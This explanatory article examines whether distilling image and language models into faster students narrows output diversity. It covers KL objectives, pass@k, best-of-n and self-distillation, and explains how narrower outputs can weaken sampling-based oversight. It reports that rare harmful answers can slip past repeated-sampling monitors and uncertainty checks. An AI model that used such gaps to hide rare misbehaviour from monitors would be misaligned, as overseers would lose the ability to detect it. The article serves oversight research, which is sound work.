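# Does distilling models into faster students reduce the output diversity that oversight uses?

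## Distillation, and how overseers use repeated samples

Distillation trains a machine-learning model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. Developers distill models because the student is normally cheaper or faster to run, and they now do this with image and video generators, chatbots, robot controllers and weather models.

A student can match its teacher on a single output and still differ from it over many. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) requested "a photo of a pink car" 256 times from Qwen-Image, an Alibaba image generator that builds each picture in 50 steps, and 256 times from Qwen-Lightning, a student of Qwen-Image that needs only a few steps. Individually, the student's pictures were sharp and convincing, but pixels varied visibly less across its 256 pictures than across the teacher's. Drawing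 more samples from the student mostly produced more versions of the same car.

Reduced variety doesn't hurt someone who wants one picture of a pink car, but it can matter to people who oversee AI systems, because they often draw many samples from a model to pick the best one, look for misbehaviour or judge the model's confidence. People disagree about how much using a student harms oversight. Some think distillation inherently narrows outputs, others attribute the narrowing to particular training objectives, and others think oversight can do without the lost variety.

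### Teacher and student

The term "distillation" goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress a large network, or the averaged predictions of several networks, into one small enough to serve many users. An image classifier gives a probability to every label, including the wrong ones. For a photo of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" is tiny, but still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". Because these ratios reflect how the teacher generalises, they trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, rather than only the correct label.

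On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. After a single bias term was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

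In this original form, distillation transfers the teacher's uncertainty to the student. Any explanation of why students produce less diverse outputs therefore has to identify how later distillation methods differ from it.

Whether distillation reduces output diversity may depend partly on what the developer is trying to save. Hinton and colleagues used it to get a smaller network, and most students distilled from language models are also smaller than their teachers. A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and a smaller student does less arithmetic per token. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and higher values flatten them. "Greedy" sampling always takes the most likely token.

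Distillation of image and video generators mostly reduces the number of sampling steps, or times the network runs, rather than the size of the model (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). Smaller students and students with fewer steps could fall short of their teachers for different reasons. A smaller network may lack the capacity to do everything its teacher can. A student with fewer steps has as many parameters as its teacher but uses far less computation for each output.

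### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Nearly all of these generators are diffusion models. Developers train one by adding noise to a clean picture and having the network predict the clean picture from the noisy one. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* (Dieleman, 2024) explains why generation therefore has to take many small steps. It starts from pure noise, when almost any picture is still possible, so jumping straight to the network's prediction would give a blurred average of a huge number of pictures. Instead, the sampler moves a small way towards the prediction, and the network predicts again from there. Each new prediction averages over a narrower range of pictures, and after some dozens of steps one sharp picture is left.

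The picture a diffusion model produces depends on its starting noise. Some samplers also add fresh noise along the way, but many distillation methods copy a deterministic version of the teacher, in which the starting noise alone determines the picture for a given prompt. All the variety among 256 pink cars then comes from 256 different samples of starting noise, and a student keeps that variety only if it still turns different noise into different pictures. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), which compares a 40-step teacher with a 4-step student, starts from the observation that students of one common type often turn different noise into similar pictures.

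Lai and colleagues describe numerical methods that need no distillation or other retraining and cut the number of steps from hundreds or thousands to between 10 and 20. Going lower takes a distilled student, called a few-step model, which finishes in one to about eight steps. Dieleman judged that reductions this large nearly always make the output worse in some way, and that methods differ in what they sacrifice. Some produce blurrier or less realistic detail, while others keep the detail but lose diversity.

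Diversity also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with distillation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the network make two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without it, and combined them like this:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction without prompt)

At w = 0, guidance has no effect. (Wang and colleagues give the scale as 1 + w, so 1 means no guidance in their experiments.) As w grows, the sampler moves away from what the model would draw without a prompt and towards features specific to the prompt. Pictures that a classifier would label confidently become more common, and borderline ones become rarer. Individual pictures improve, but the set becomes more uniform. A heavily guided teacher's output is therefore already narrow, and the effect of guidance can be mistaken for the effect of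 distillation unless a comparison between teacher and student separates the two.

### Forward and reverse KL

A student that cannot copy its teacher perfectly must get something wrong, and the training objective influences what. Many objectives rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. Write p(x) for the probability the teacher gives to an output x and q(x) for the student's. The divergence comes in two directions:

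forward KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs. If the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often does, the ratio p/q becomes very large, and Lai and colleagues point out that the divergence is infinite if the student gives it no probability at all. A student trained this way has to cover everything the teacher does. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs. An output the student never produces adds nothing to the sum, so reverse KL penalizes the student little for leaving outputs out and heavily for producing ones the teacher avoids.

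Suppose the teacher draws a car facing left 49% of the time, a car facing right 49% of the time, and an ugly blend of the two 2% of the time. The left-facing and right-facing cars are modes, meaning distinct kinds of output with substantial probability. Suppose also that the student is too limited to copy this distribution and can only end up in one of two states.

| | Faces left | Faces right | Smear | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
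|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Wide student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Forward KL is much lower for the wide student. Nearly all of the narrow student's forward KL comes from the right-facing cars it hardly ever draws, which contribute 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, before the other two terms bring the total down. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because the wide student's smears add 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.02), or 0.96. Neither student is much good, since the narrow one leaves out nearly all right-facing cars and about a third of the wide one's pictures are smears.

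The reverse KL result is close, though. If the wide student put 30% on smears instead of 34%, and 35% on each good mode, its reverse KL would fall to 0.58, below the narrow student's. Reverse KL favors narrow students without guaranteeing one. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero in both directions. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) applies both formulas to language models token by token and proves that the two objectives push a student in nearly the same direction when it is close to its teacher. The choice of objective therefore matters more the further the student is from matching the teacher.

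Distribution-matching distillation, a large family of methods for training few-step image models, usually minimises a reverse KL between the distributions of the student's and the teacher's finished pictures. The main alternative, consistency distillation, trains the student to jump from any point on the teacher's path from noise to picture straight to the end of that path, without comparing distributions.

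### Entropy, diversity, coverage and calibration

A model's outputs can be "narrow" in at least four senses, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and equals zero when one outcome is certain. In the car example, the teacher's entropy is 0.78, the narrow student's is 0.11 and the wide student's is 1.10. The wide student's entropy is higher than the teacher's only because it produces so many smears, so higher entropy is not necessarily better.

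Diversity is how much samples for the same input differ in content. Entropy can be high even when there is no diversity. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers the same question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are three phrasings of one answer. Language-model researchers usually compute entropy over tokens, so a change in entropy may reflect only a change in phrasing.

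Coverage is the share of inputs, or of valid kinds of output, that repeated sampling eventually reaches. Reaching a rare kind of output can take many samples. The narrow student has lost most of its entropy but still draws a right-facing car once in a hundred tries, so 16 samples have a 15% chance of including one and 300 samples have a 95% chance. Its coverage is intact if overseers can take 300 samples.

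Calibration is agreement between the uncertainty a model expresses and how often, or how far, it is wrong. A model can become less diverse and stay calibrated. A model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten is well calibrated if that answer is right 90% of the time. Diversity also doesn't guarantee calibration. If a model's answers vary as much on easy questions as on hard ones, the variation doesn't help overseers predict when it is wrong.

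### Pass@k and why curves cross

Researchers often measure coverage with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes a check, averaged over inputs. The measure comes from code generation, where the check is whether a program runs correctly, and Wang and colleagues applied it to images, using automatic graders. If a single sample passes on a given input with probability q, then at least one of k samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples per input, where n is larger than k, count how many pass, and calculate the probability that a random set of k from those n includes at least one that passed.

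In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, the teacher succeeds 30% of the time on each. The student succeeds 90% of the time on five of them and never on the other five. With one sample per prompt, the expected share of prompts with at least one success is 0.45 for the student and 0.30 for the teacher. With two samples, the teacher is slightly ahead, at 0.51 to 0.495. With sixteen, the teacher reaches 0.997, while the student levels off at 0.50 because more samples don't help on the five prompts it never solves.

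The curves cross because extra tries help most on inputs with a modest chance of success, barely help where success is nearly certain, and cannot help where it is impossible. Since 1 − (1 − q)^k is a concave function of q, an uneven spread of success rates across inputs lowers pass@k at every k above one, for a given average. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, illustrates the scale with one problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts and another that it solves once in ten thousand. The difference is barely noticeable at k = 1, but with 256 attempts the model solves the first with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.025.

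Wang and colleagues tested the measure on guidance, whose effect on diversity was already known. They ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image model, at guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7 and recorded the best score among k pictures, which is similar to pass@k but suits graders that give scores instead of a pass or fail. Scale 7 scored highest with a single picture, but scale 3.5 overtook it after a few draws, and eventually so did scale 1, which is unguided. The pattern has exceptions. With another model, FLUX.1-dev, scale 3.5 scored highest for every number of pictures on the same benchmark.

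But a crossing on a graph is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang re-examined nine public language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to test the common belief that such models beat their originals at small k and lose to them at large k. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of the nine showed a crossing that narrowly met Yang's statistical standard, and none did after correction for multiple tests. The length limit also distorted the results, because the grader marked unfinished answers as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of room in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. A student that writes shorter answers than its teacher would have the same unearned advantage.

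Pass@k also doesn't measure diversity among successes. A student that drew the same flawless pink car every time would get the maximum score of 1 at every k.

### What overseers do with many samples

The most familiar use is best-of-n, which means drawing n samples and keeping the one that a scorer or a human reviewer rates highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as a widely used way to improve a language model's behaviour without retraining. The scorer is usually a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Best-of-n requires coverage within n draws, meaning that at least one of the samples has to be good. It does not matter whether the other samples are varied, or how often the model would have produced the winner.

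Best-of-n also needs a reliable scorer. In an experiment on school-level mathematics problems in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the winning answer's score kept rising with n, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. Every extra draw is another chance to find a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. Sriraman and Block nevertheless prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the model and the scorer, best-of-n with a properly tuned n is as good as any method at producing responses that win pairwise comparisons. Loss of coverage may hurt less in practice than pass@k suggests, if the scorer could not have reliably picked out the good answers from a wider range anyway. A 4-step student can also make roughly ten pictures with the compute a 40-step teacher uses for one, so a comparison at equal compute may come out differently from one at equal n.

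Overseers who monitor a model by repeated sampling look for its worst output instead of its best. Evaluators of language model behaviour typically sample many transcripts and inspect them with automated tools, according to *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models, without using tricks to get round the training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled greedily once per request. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the two models differed in risk even though they looked equally safe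 on one sample per request.

Finding rare, unwanted outputs by repeated sampling again depends on coverage, and the chance of finding one is calculated like pass@k, with harm in place of success. A test of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of catching a behaviour that appears once in a thousand samples, but only a 1% chance if the student produces it once in a hundred thousand. The student does misbehave less, which is good, but Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day even a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about once a day on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts, loses resolution when they become rare enough. The problem is worse if overseers sample a fast student to learn about its slower teacher, because the teacher may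 still have a behaviour that is missing from the student's samples.

The last use of repeated samples is to estimate uncertainty, which requires calibration. Farquhar and colleagues, who present their method as a way to help oversee models whose errors people might not spot, ask a model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning, which they call semantic entropy. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Such disagreement suggests that the model is making its answer up. They acknowledge that the method cannot catch an error the model repeats every time. It also depends on samples that vary when the model is unsure, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models tuned to follow instructions may show little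 variation in meaning even when they are uncertain. Distillation could have the same effect on a student, and overseers might then be unable to tell from ten matching answers whether the student knows the answer.

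## The case that distillation narrows outputs by its nature

Distillation can narrow a model's outputs through four mechanisms, but each depends on conditions that developers can often change, so it is too strong to call the narrowing inherent. A student that learns only from its own samples gets little or no correction for outputs it never produces. A student that learns from one stored answer per prompt never sees the alternatives. A student that generates its output in a single step may be unable to produce widely different kinds of output. A model that acts as its own teacher can end up with less varied outputs than it started with, even if training works perfectly.

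### Learning only from the student's own samples

Distribution-matching distillation usually minimises a reverse KL. Let z be the starting noise and x = G(z) the picture the student makes from it. With p for the teacher's probability density and q for the student's,

reverse KL = average over z of [ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

Suppose a training step slightly changes one of the student's parameters, θ. This affects the loss in two ways: each picture x moves, and the density q changes at every fixed point. The second effect averages to zero over the student's samples, because q always sums to one and must lose in some places whatever it gains in others. Only the movement of the pictures is left:

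slope of reverse KL in θ = average over z of [(∇ ln q(x) − ∇ ln p(x)) · dx/dθ]

The term ∇ ln p(x) is the teacher's "score" at x, the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise its log-probability fastest. The slope is therefore the student's score minus the teacher's, and training moves in the opposite direction. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, explain that the teacher's score moves pictures towards the teacher's modes, while the student's spreads them apart. The teacher supplies its own score, and a second diffusion model, trained continually on the student's pictures, estimates the student's.

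Suppose the teacher draws left-facing and right-facing cars half the time each, with nothing in between. The student draws left-facing cars exactly as the teacher does and never draws a right-facing one. Wherever the student draws, its density q(x) is twice the teacher's density p(x), so ln q(x) − ln p(x) is always ln 2. The reverse KL is therefore 0.69, but because the difference is constant, the two scores are equal, the gradient is zero and training stops. The gradient is also zero if 99% of the teacher's cars face right. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Forcing Distillation*, blame this lack of a signal for the low diversity of few-step video models.

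Replacing the reverse KL doesn't fully solve the problem. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) proved that for a large family of objectives, including both directions of KL, the gradient is the same difference in scores times a weight that depends on p(x)/q(x), still averaged over the student's own samples. For forward KL the weight is p(x)/q(x), which is 0.5 for every car the student draws in the example. The difference in scores is zero for those cars, so the gradient is still zero. Forward KL helps once the student draws an occasional right-facing car, because that sample gets a very large weight, but a gradient that depends on a few rare samples is noisy. Xu and colleagues found that objectives with better coverage generally did best on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, while less noisy objectives did better on larger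 datasets.

The derivation so far leaves out the noise that practical methods add. Yin and colleagues add it to each picture before computing the two scores, which blurs the modes into one another. If the two kinds of car are points ten units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the right-hand mode has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² in the teacher's score at the left-hand point. If the standard deviation is 10, its weight is 38%. A missing mode therefore affects the gradient, but only through heavily blurred pictures.

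The student's score may not be enough to prevent collapse. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) describes it as a defence because it pushes samples away from places where the student already draws too often. In a toy example with two modes, Yin and colleagues found that using the teacher's score alone made every sample collapse onto the nearest mode. Adding the student's score spread the samples over more of that mode, but they still missed the other one entirely.

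A one-step student also has a poor starting point. It begins as a copy of the teacher, run once on pure noise, so its first images are blurred averages, and it must then learn to produce the separate modes.

The obvious remedy is to also train the student on a signal from outside its own samples. Yin and colleagues stored samples of starting noise with the picture the teacher made from each, and penalised the student for making a different picture from the same noise. With this loss, the toy student recovered both modes. On CIFAR-10, producing enough pairs took less than 1% of the training compute. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) notes that the method's successor, DMD2, instead updates the estimate of the student's score more often, which stabilises training.

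Chen and colleagues further trained a DMD2 video student and, in about half of the steps, computed the teacher's score on a reference video instead of the student's own video. This recovered 44% to 67% of the lost variety in camera movement, depending on the measure, but only 9% to 14% of the lost variety in what the videos showed. Outside data can therefore restore some of the lost variety.

The mechanism is a serious problem for distribution matching, but it doesn't apply to all distillation. Consistency distillation follows the teacher's paths, and Hinton and colleagues trained their student on a fixed set of images, so neither method depends on the student first happening to produce the right output.

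### One stored answer per prompt

A common way to distil a language model is to have the teacher answer each prompt once and train the student on the stored answers. Suppose the teacher answers a certain kind of question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The entropy of its answers is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats. But each prompt is stored with only one answer, A or B. Training minimises −ln q, where q is the student's probability of giving the stored answer, and this loss reaches zero when q is 1.

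A student that memorises its training data therefore has zero entropy on every prompt. Over 1,000 such prompts it answers A about 700 times and B about 300 times, so in aggregate it looks as varied as the teacher. But an overseer who draws ten samples for one prompt gets the same answer ten times.

A student that generalises keeps much more of the teacher's diversity. The stored answers were sampled at random, so nothing in a prompt predicts whether its answer is A or B. If the student treats all 1,000 prompts alike, it must give A the same probability q on each one. The average loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.7. At that value the student has the teacher's full 0.61 nats of entropy on every prompt, even though it saw only one answer to each.

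For this to work, the data must contain many similar prompts on which the teacher is similarly divided, and the student must be unable to memorise them. It fails on a prompt unlike any other, or when a large student makes many passes over a small dataset. The stored answers must also be random draws from the teacher. If the developer stores the teacher's most likely answer each time, all 1,000 prompts are paired with A, and the student learns to answer A on similar new prompts too.

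Developers can check which of these is happening from the student's training loss. Zucchet and Linderman proved that once this kind of training has converged, the student's average entropy on its training data equals its training loss. Both are zero for the memorising student and 0.61 for the generalising one. Entropy and loss also matched closely in OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on the data each model had last trained on. A loss well below the teacher's entropy therefore suggests memorisation.

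Even a student that memorises keeps more diversity if more answers are stored. With four random answers per prompt, it would keep 0.46 of the 0.61 nats on average. The student can also be trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token, as in Hinton and colleagues' soft targets. It is then trained on the 70:30 split at the point where the two answers diverge, even in a text that goes on to give A, although it gets no practice at continuing after B. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which covers students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, also distinguishes training on the stored token, which concentrates the student's probability on that token, from matching the teacher's full distribution, which preserves the alternatives. It uses reverse KL, so even a mode-dropping objective can preserve more than a single stored answer does.

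### How steep a one-step student must be

All the variety in a one-step student's pictures comes from its starting noise, which is drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution. A neural network is a continuous function, so similar noise gives similar pictures. To produce two separate groups of pictures, the student has to map the noise on either side of some boundary to different groups, and noise near the boundary gives pictures in between. The student can keep those in-between pictures rare only if a tiny change in the noise near the boundary makes a large change in the picture.

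Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out how steep. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between two inputs. If the target consists of two equal bell-shaped modes, each with standard deviation 1 and with centres a distance d apart, then an exact match requires

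Lipschitz constant ≥ exp(d²/8)

The minimum is 7.4 for modes 4 units apart and about 268,000 for modes 10 units apart. No choice of boundary lowers these minimums, because any boundary that splits a bell-shaped cloud in half runs through at least as much of it as a straight cut through the centre.

A student that isn't steep enough has to either produce samples between modes or drop modes. Salmona and colleagues trained two older kinds of one-step generator on modes 20 units apart. Variational autoencoders filled the gap with in-between samples, while generative adversarial networks lost parts of the target. When they limited the steepness of an adversarial network to 1, it concentrated on one mode. *Reverse Markov Learning* (2025) reports a one-step model that captured the modes well but was too smooth and produced many unrealistic samples between them. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative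 Behavioral Cloning* (2026) derives a similar limit for robot controllers. The limit doesn't determine which failure occurs, but reverse KL favours dropping modes.

Diffusion models largely avoid this trade-off. In the same experiment, a diffusion model reproduced both modes with a network that was not especially steep. Salmona and colleagues attribute this to using the network repeatedly, since each step can stretch distances again. Few-step students give up much of that repetition. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) shows that the whole path from noise to picture can stretch distances by at most e^L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's velocity (the direction and speed at which it moves a noisy picture). It also shows that this limit falls as the number of steps falls. With n equal steps, the limit is (1 + L/n)^n.

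The table uses L = 10 as an example. Its last column gives the smallest share of outputs that must end up in the wrong place when there are two equal modes 10 units apart with nothing between them. This share comes from another bound by Salmona and colleagues.

| Steps | Greatest possible stretch | Smallest misplaced share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 150 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 0.02% |

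These are best cases, and a real student could do worse. But a good approximation needs far less steepness than an exact match, and in this example going from one step to four removes most of the unavoidable error.

Students can also become steeper than their teachers. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) measured how strongly image models respond to small random changes in a noisy input. SD3.5 Turbo, a few-step student, was typically 1.81 times as sensitive as its teacher. FLUX Schnell's teacher is undisclosed, but the student was 4.78 times as sensitive as FLUX Dev, the closest public model. A student that Ziv and Sharif made by consistency distillation was 1.01 times as sensitive as its teacher. However, a random change rarely points from one mode towards another, so these measurements don't show whether the students are steep enough in the directions that do.

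Developers can also get round the limit by adding fresh noise between steps, so that the output no longer depends on a single cloud of noise. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) describes a four-step student that uses this method, adopted after SDXL, a large image model, proved hard to distil into one step. A few more steps can bring a student very close to its teacher. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) compared models by FID, a distance between generated and real images that reflects both quality and variety. The teacher scored 1.19, an 8-step student 1.26 and their best one-step student 2.65, though the two students also differed in training method.

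It's also unclear how often the limit applies. Salmona and colleagues call it an open problem whether natural images form separate modes. For example, a continuous series of plausible images can show a car turning from left to right, so no gap separates the left-facing images from the right-facing ones. The limit doesn't apply to language models, because they make a new random choice at every token.

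### When a model is its own teacher

In ordinary distillation, a perfect student would match its teacher, but in self-distillation the teacher is the same model with extra help, and a perfectly trained student can give less varied outputs than the model did at the start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies the case where the help is a correct answer. The model answers a question several times, a checker identifies the correct attempts, and one of them is added to the teacher's prompt as a demonstration. The student then trains on its own attempts, with the teacher's probabilities as the target at each token. This is called on-policy distillation, and it is used here to make the model more accurate rather than faster.

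Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y to some question, and π₀(y | c) for its probability after seeing demonstration c. Training minimises the reverse KL between student and teacher, averaged over demonstrations, plus β times the reverse KL between the student and the starting model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that the best possible student is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp[ (average over c of i(y; c)) / (1 + β) ]

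i(y; c) = ln [π₀(y | c) / π₀(y)]

The quantity i is the pointwise conditional mutual information. It is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Training therefore favours answers that resemble the demonstrations, and most demonstrations are of the common kind.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it by geometry 20% of the time and otherwise gets it wrong. Three quarters of the demonstrations will use algebra. Suppose also that seeing an algebraic demonstration changes the model's probabilities to 90% for algebra and 5% for geometry, and seeing a geometric one changes them to 30% and 65%. The average of i is then 0.13 for algebra and −0.75 for geometry. With β = 0, self-distillation raises the ratio of algebra to geometry from 3 to 7.2. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally, with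 the same kind of penalty for leaving the starting model, keeps the ratio at 3 at its optimum. Self-distillation would also keep the ratio at 3 if the demonstrations supported both methods equally, and would lower it if they supported geometry more.

The proof assumes a fixed teacher. In practice the teacher usually changes along with the student, so each round of narrowing can lead to more. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show this with a model that chooses among 100 actions, divided into four quarters, two of which earn a reward. They built the teacher from the student's own probabilities, raised near a sampled correct action. Under self-distillation, the model collapsed onto whichever rewarded quarter it had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the penalty β. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it kept both rewarded quarters with any penalty above zero. The example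 shows how the loop works, but its teacher favours actions near the sampled one by construction, so whether language models behave this way has to be tested.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested that by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find paths through graphs. Each route to the target ran through a chain of related words, such as birds or fruits, and some training routes were shorter and easier than others. The self-distilled model did well with one attempt per graph, but further attempts added little. Over 64 attempts, it also used fewer kinds of route than the models trained with GRPO. It failed completely on graphs that required a wider range of routes because a missing link blocked the way to one of two possible endpoints. The student's routes stayed uniform even when other models provided more varied demonstrations.

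They then trained two larger models on multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the average pass@k over four subjects.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one sample and worse with sixteen, although on materials science the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead at both. The pass@16 figures are hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice. A model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in sixteen tries, so some of GRPO's advantage could come from inconsistent guessing. The graph results are stronger evidence, because guessing a whole path correctly is much harder.

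A developer who monitors only token entropy could miss this loss of alternatives. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than those trained with GRPO, even though their pass@16 was lower. On the graphs, the self-distilled model had lower token entropy, but the measure did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version with a bonus for varied routes, which was clearly more diverse.

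The algebra works for any extra information in the teacher's prompt, such as an error message from a program, but the narrowing depends on whether that information favours answers that were already common. An error message concerns the student's own attempt, so it need not favour the usual solution. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test such feedback. Ordinary distillation from a separate teacher has no demonstration to cause this narrowing, so the result gives no reason to expect a student trained for speed to be narrower than its teacher.

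Even with sampled demonstrations, the size of the effect depends on the training setup. In self-distillation on chemistry questions, Zucchet and Linderman saw token entropy collapse under reverse KL, and when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student. A compromise between reverse and forward KL, combined with a slowly changing teacher, prevented the collapse. The direction matters because reverse KL leads to a geometric average of the teacher's distributions over the demonstrations, which sharply lowers the probability of an answer that most demonstrations make unlikely, while forward KL leads to an ordinary average. In the algebra and geometry example, with the same demonstrations and no penalty, forward KL would make algebra 3.75 times as likely as geometry instead of 7.2 times.

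## The case that the training objective is to blame, not speed

Zucchet and Linderman trained the same small language model with different objectives, and its entropy rose or fell depending mainly on the direction of the KL divergence. The students were equally fast, so speed can't explain this large difference. Zucchet and Linderman's theory explains why the objective matters and when it stops mattering. Speculative decoding is separate evidence, because it makes a language model faster without changing its output probabilities.

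### When the choice of objective matters

An exact copy of the teacher minimizes both forward and reverse KL, so the choice between them matters only when the student doesn't match the teacher, and it matters little when the mismatch is small. Suppose the teacher chooses between two words with equal probability. If the student's split is 55:45, forward and reverse KL are both 0.0050. If it is 95:5, forward KL is 0.83 and reverse KL is 0.49.

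But "slightly short" has to hold for every token, including rare ones. Suppose the teacher uses some word once in 1,000 draws and the student uses it once in 100,000. The forward KL is 0.0036 and the reverse KL is 0.0009, so the student looks nearly perfect by either measure. An overseer would still need a hundred times as many samples to find that word. Zucchet and Linderman point out that KL weights each mismatch by its probability, so a low average can hide large relative errors on rare tokens, where the two objectives differ most.

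Speed is therefore still partly to blame. A student usually fails to match its teacher because it is smaller or takes fewer steps, which affects how large the error is, while the objective affects what kind of error the student makes.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

A language model computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

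q(j) = exp(z_j) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of all the exponentials, makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying every logit by a number above one sharpens the distribution, and multiplying by a number below one flattens it. Training can do either by rescaling the weights of the last layer.

Forward KL training minimises the average of −ln q(j) over the teacher's tokens. This average, the cross-entropy, equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. If training multiplies every logit by 1 + ε, for a tiny ε, the loss changes at the rate

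slope = (average z over the student's tokens) − (average z over the teacher's tokens)

Once training has converged, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, so this slope is zero on average over the training data. Since ln q(j) is z_j − ln Z, and ln Z is the same for every token, the averages of −ln q(j) must be equal too. Over the student's own tokens, that average is the student's entropy. Over the teacher's tokens, it is the cross-entropy. Therefore

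student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

If the teacher's entropy is 1.0 nats and the student is still 0.2 nats away from it, the student's entropy is 1.2 nats.

The narrow student in the car example, which drew left-facing cars 98% of the time, violates the identity. Its entropy was 0.11, but the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL is 2.36. Forward KL training could not stop there if it were free to rescale the logits, because flattening them would lower the loss. The wide student nearly satisfies the identity, since its entropy was 1.10 and the sum is 1.11.

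The identity holds if the model has a softmax output layer whose scale training can adjust, training has reached a stationary point, and both sides are measured on the training data. The student doesn't have to be close to its teacher or to have found the best possible solution. But the identity holds only on average, so the student can still have less entropy than the teacher in some contexts.

Although real training runs stop before full convergence, entropy closely matched loss in OLMo 2 and in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Among the OLMo 2 models, larger ones had lower losses and therefore lower entropy. Likewise, a small student that can't match its teacher should have an output distribution that is too broad, rather than too narrow, when trained with forward KL.

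Forward KL keeps a student from being narrower, on average, than its training data, but that data can be narrower than the model that produced it. This is why a student that memorises one stored answer per prompt ends up with zero entropy, even though training on stored answers is a form of forward KL. The effective teacher in that case is the training data, which has no entropy when each prompt has only one answer, and the student matches it exactly.

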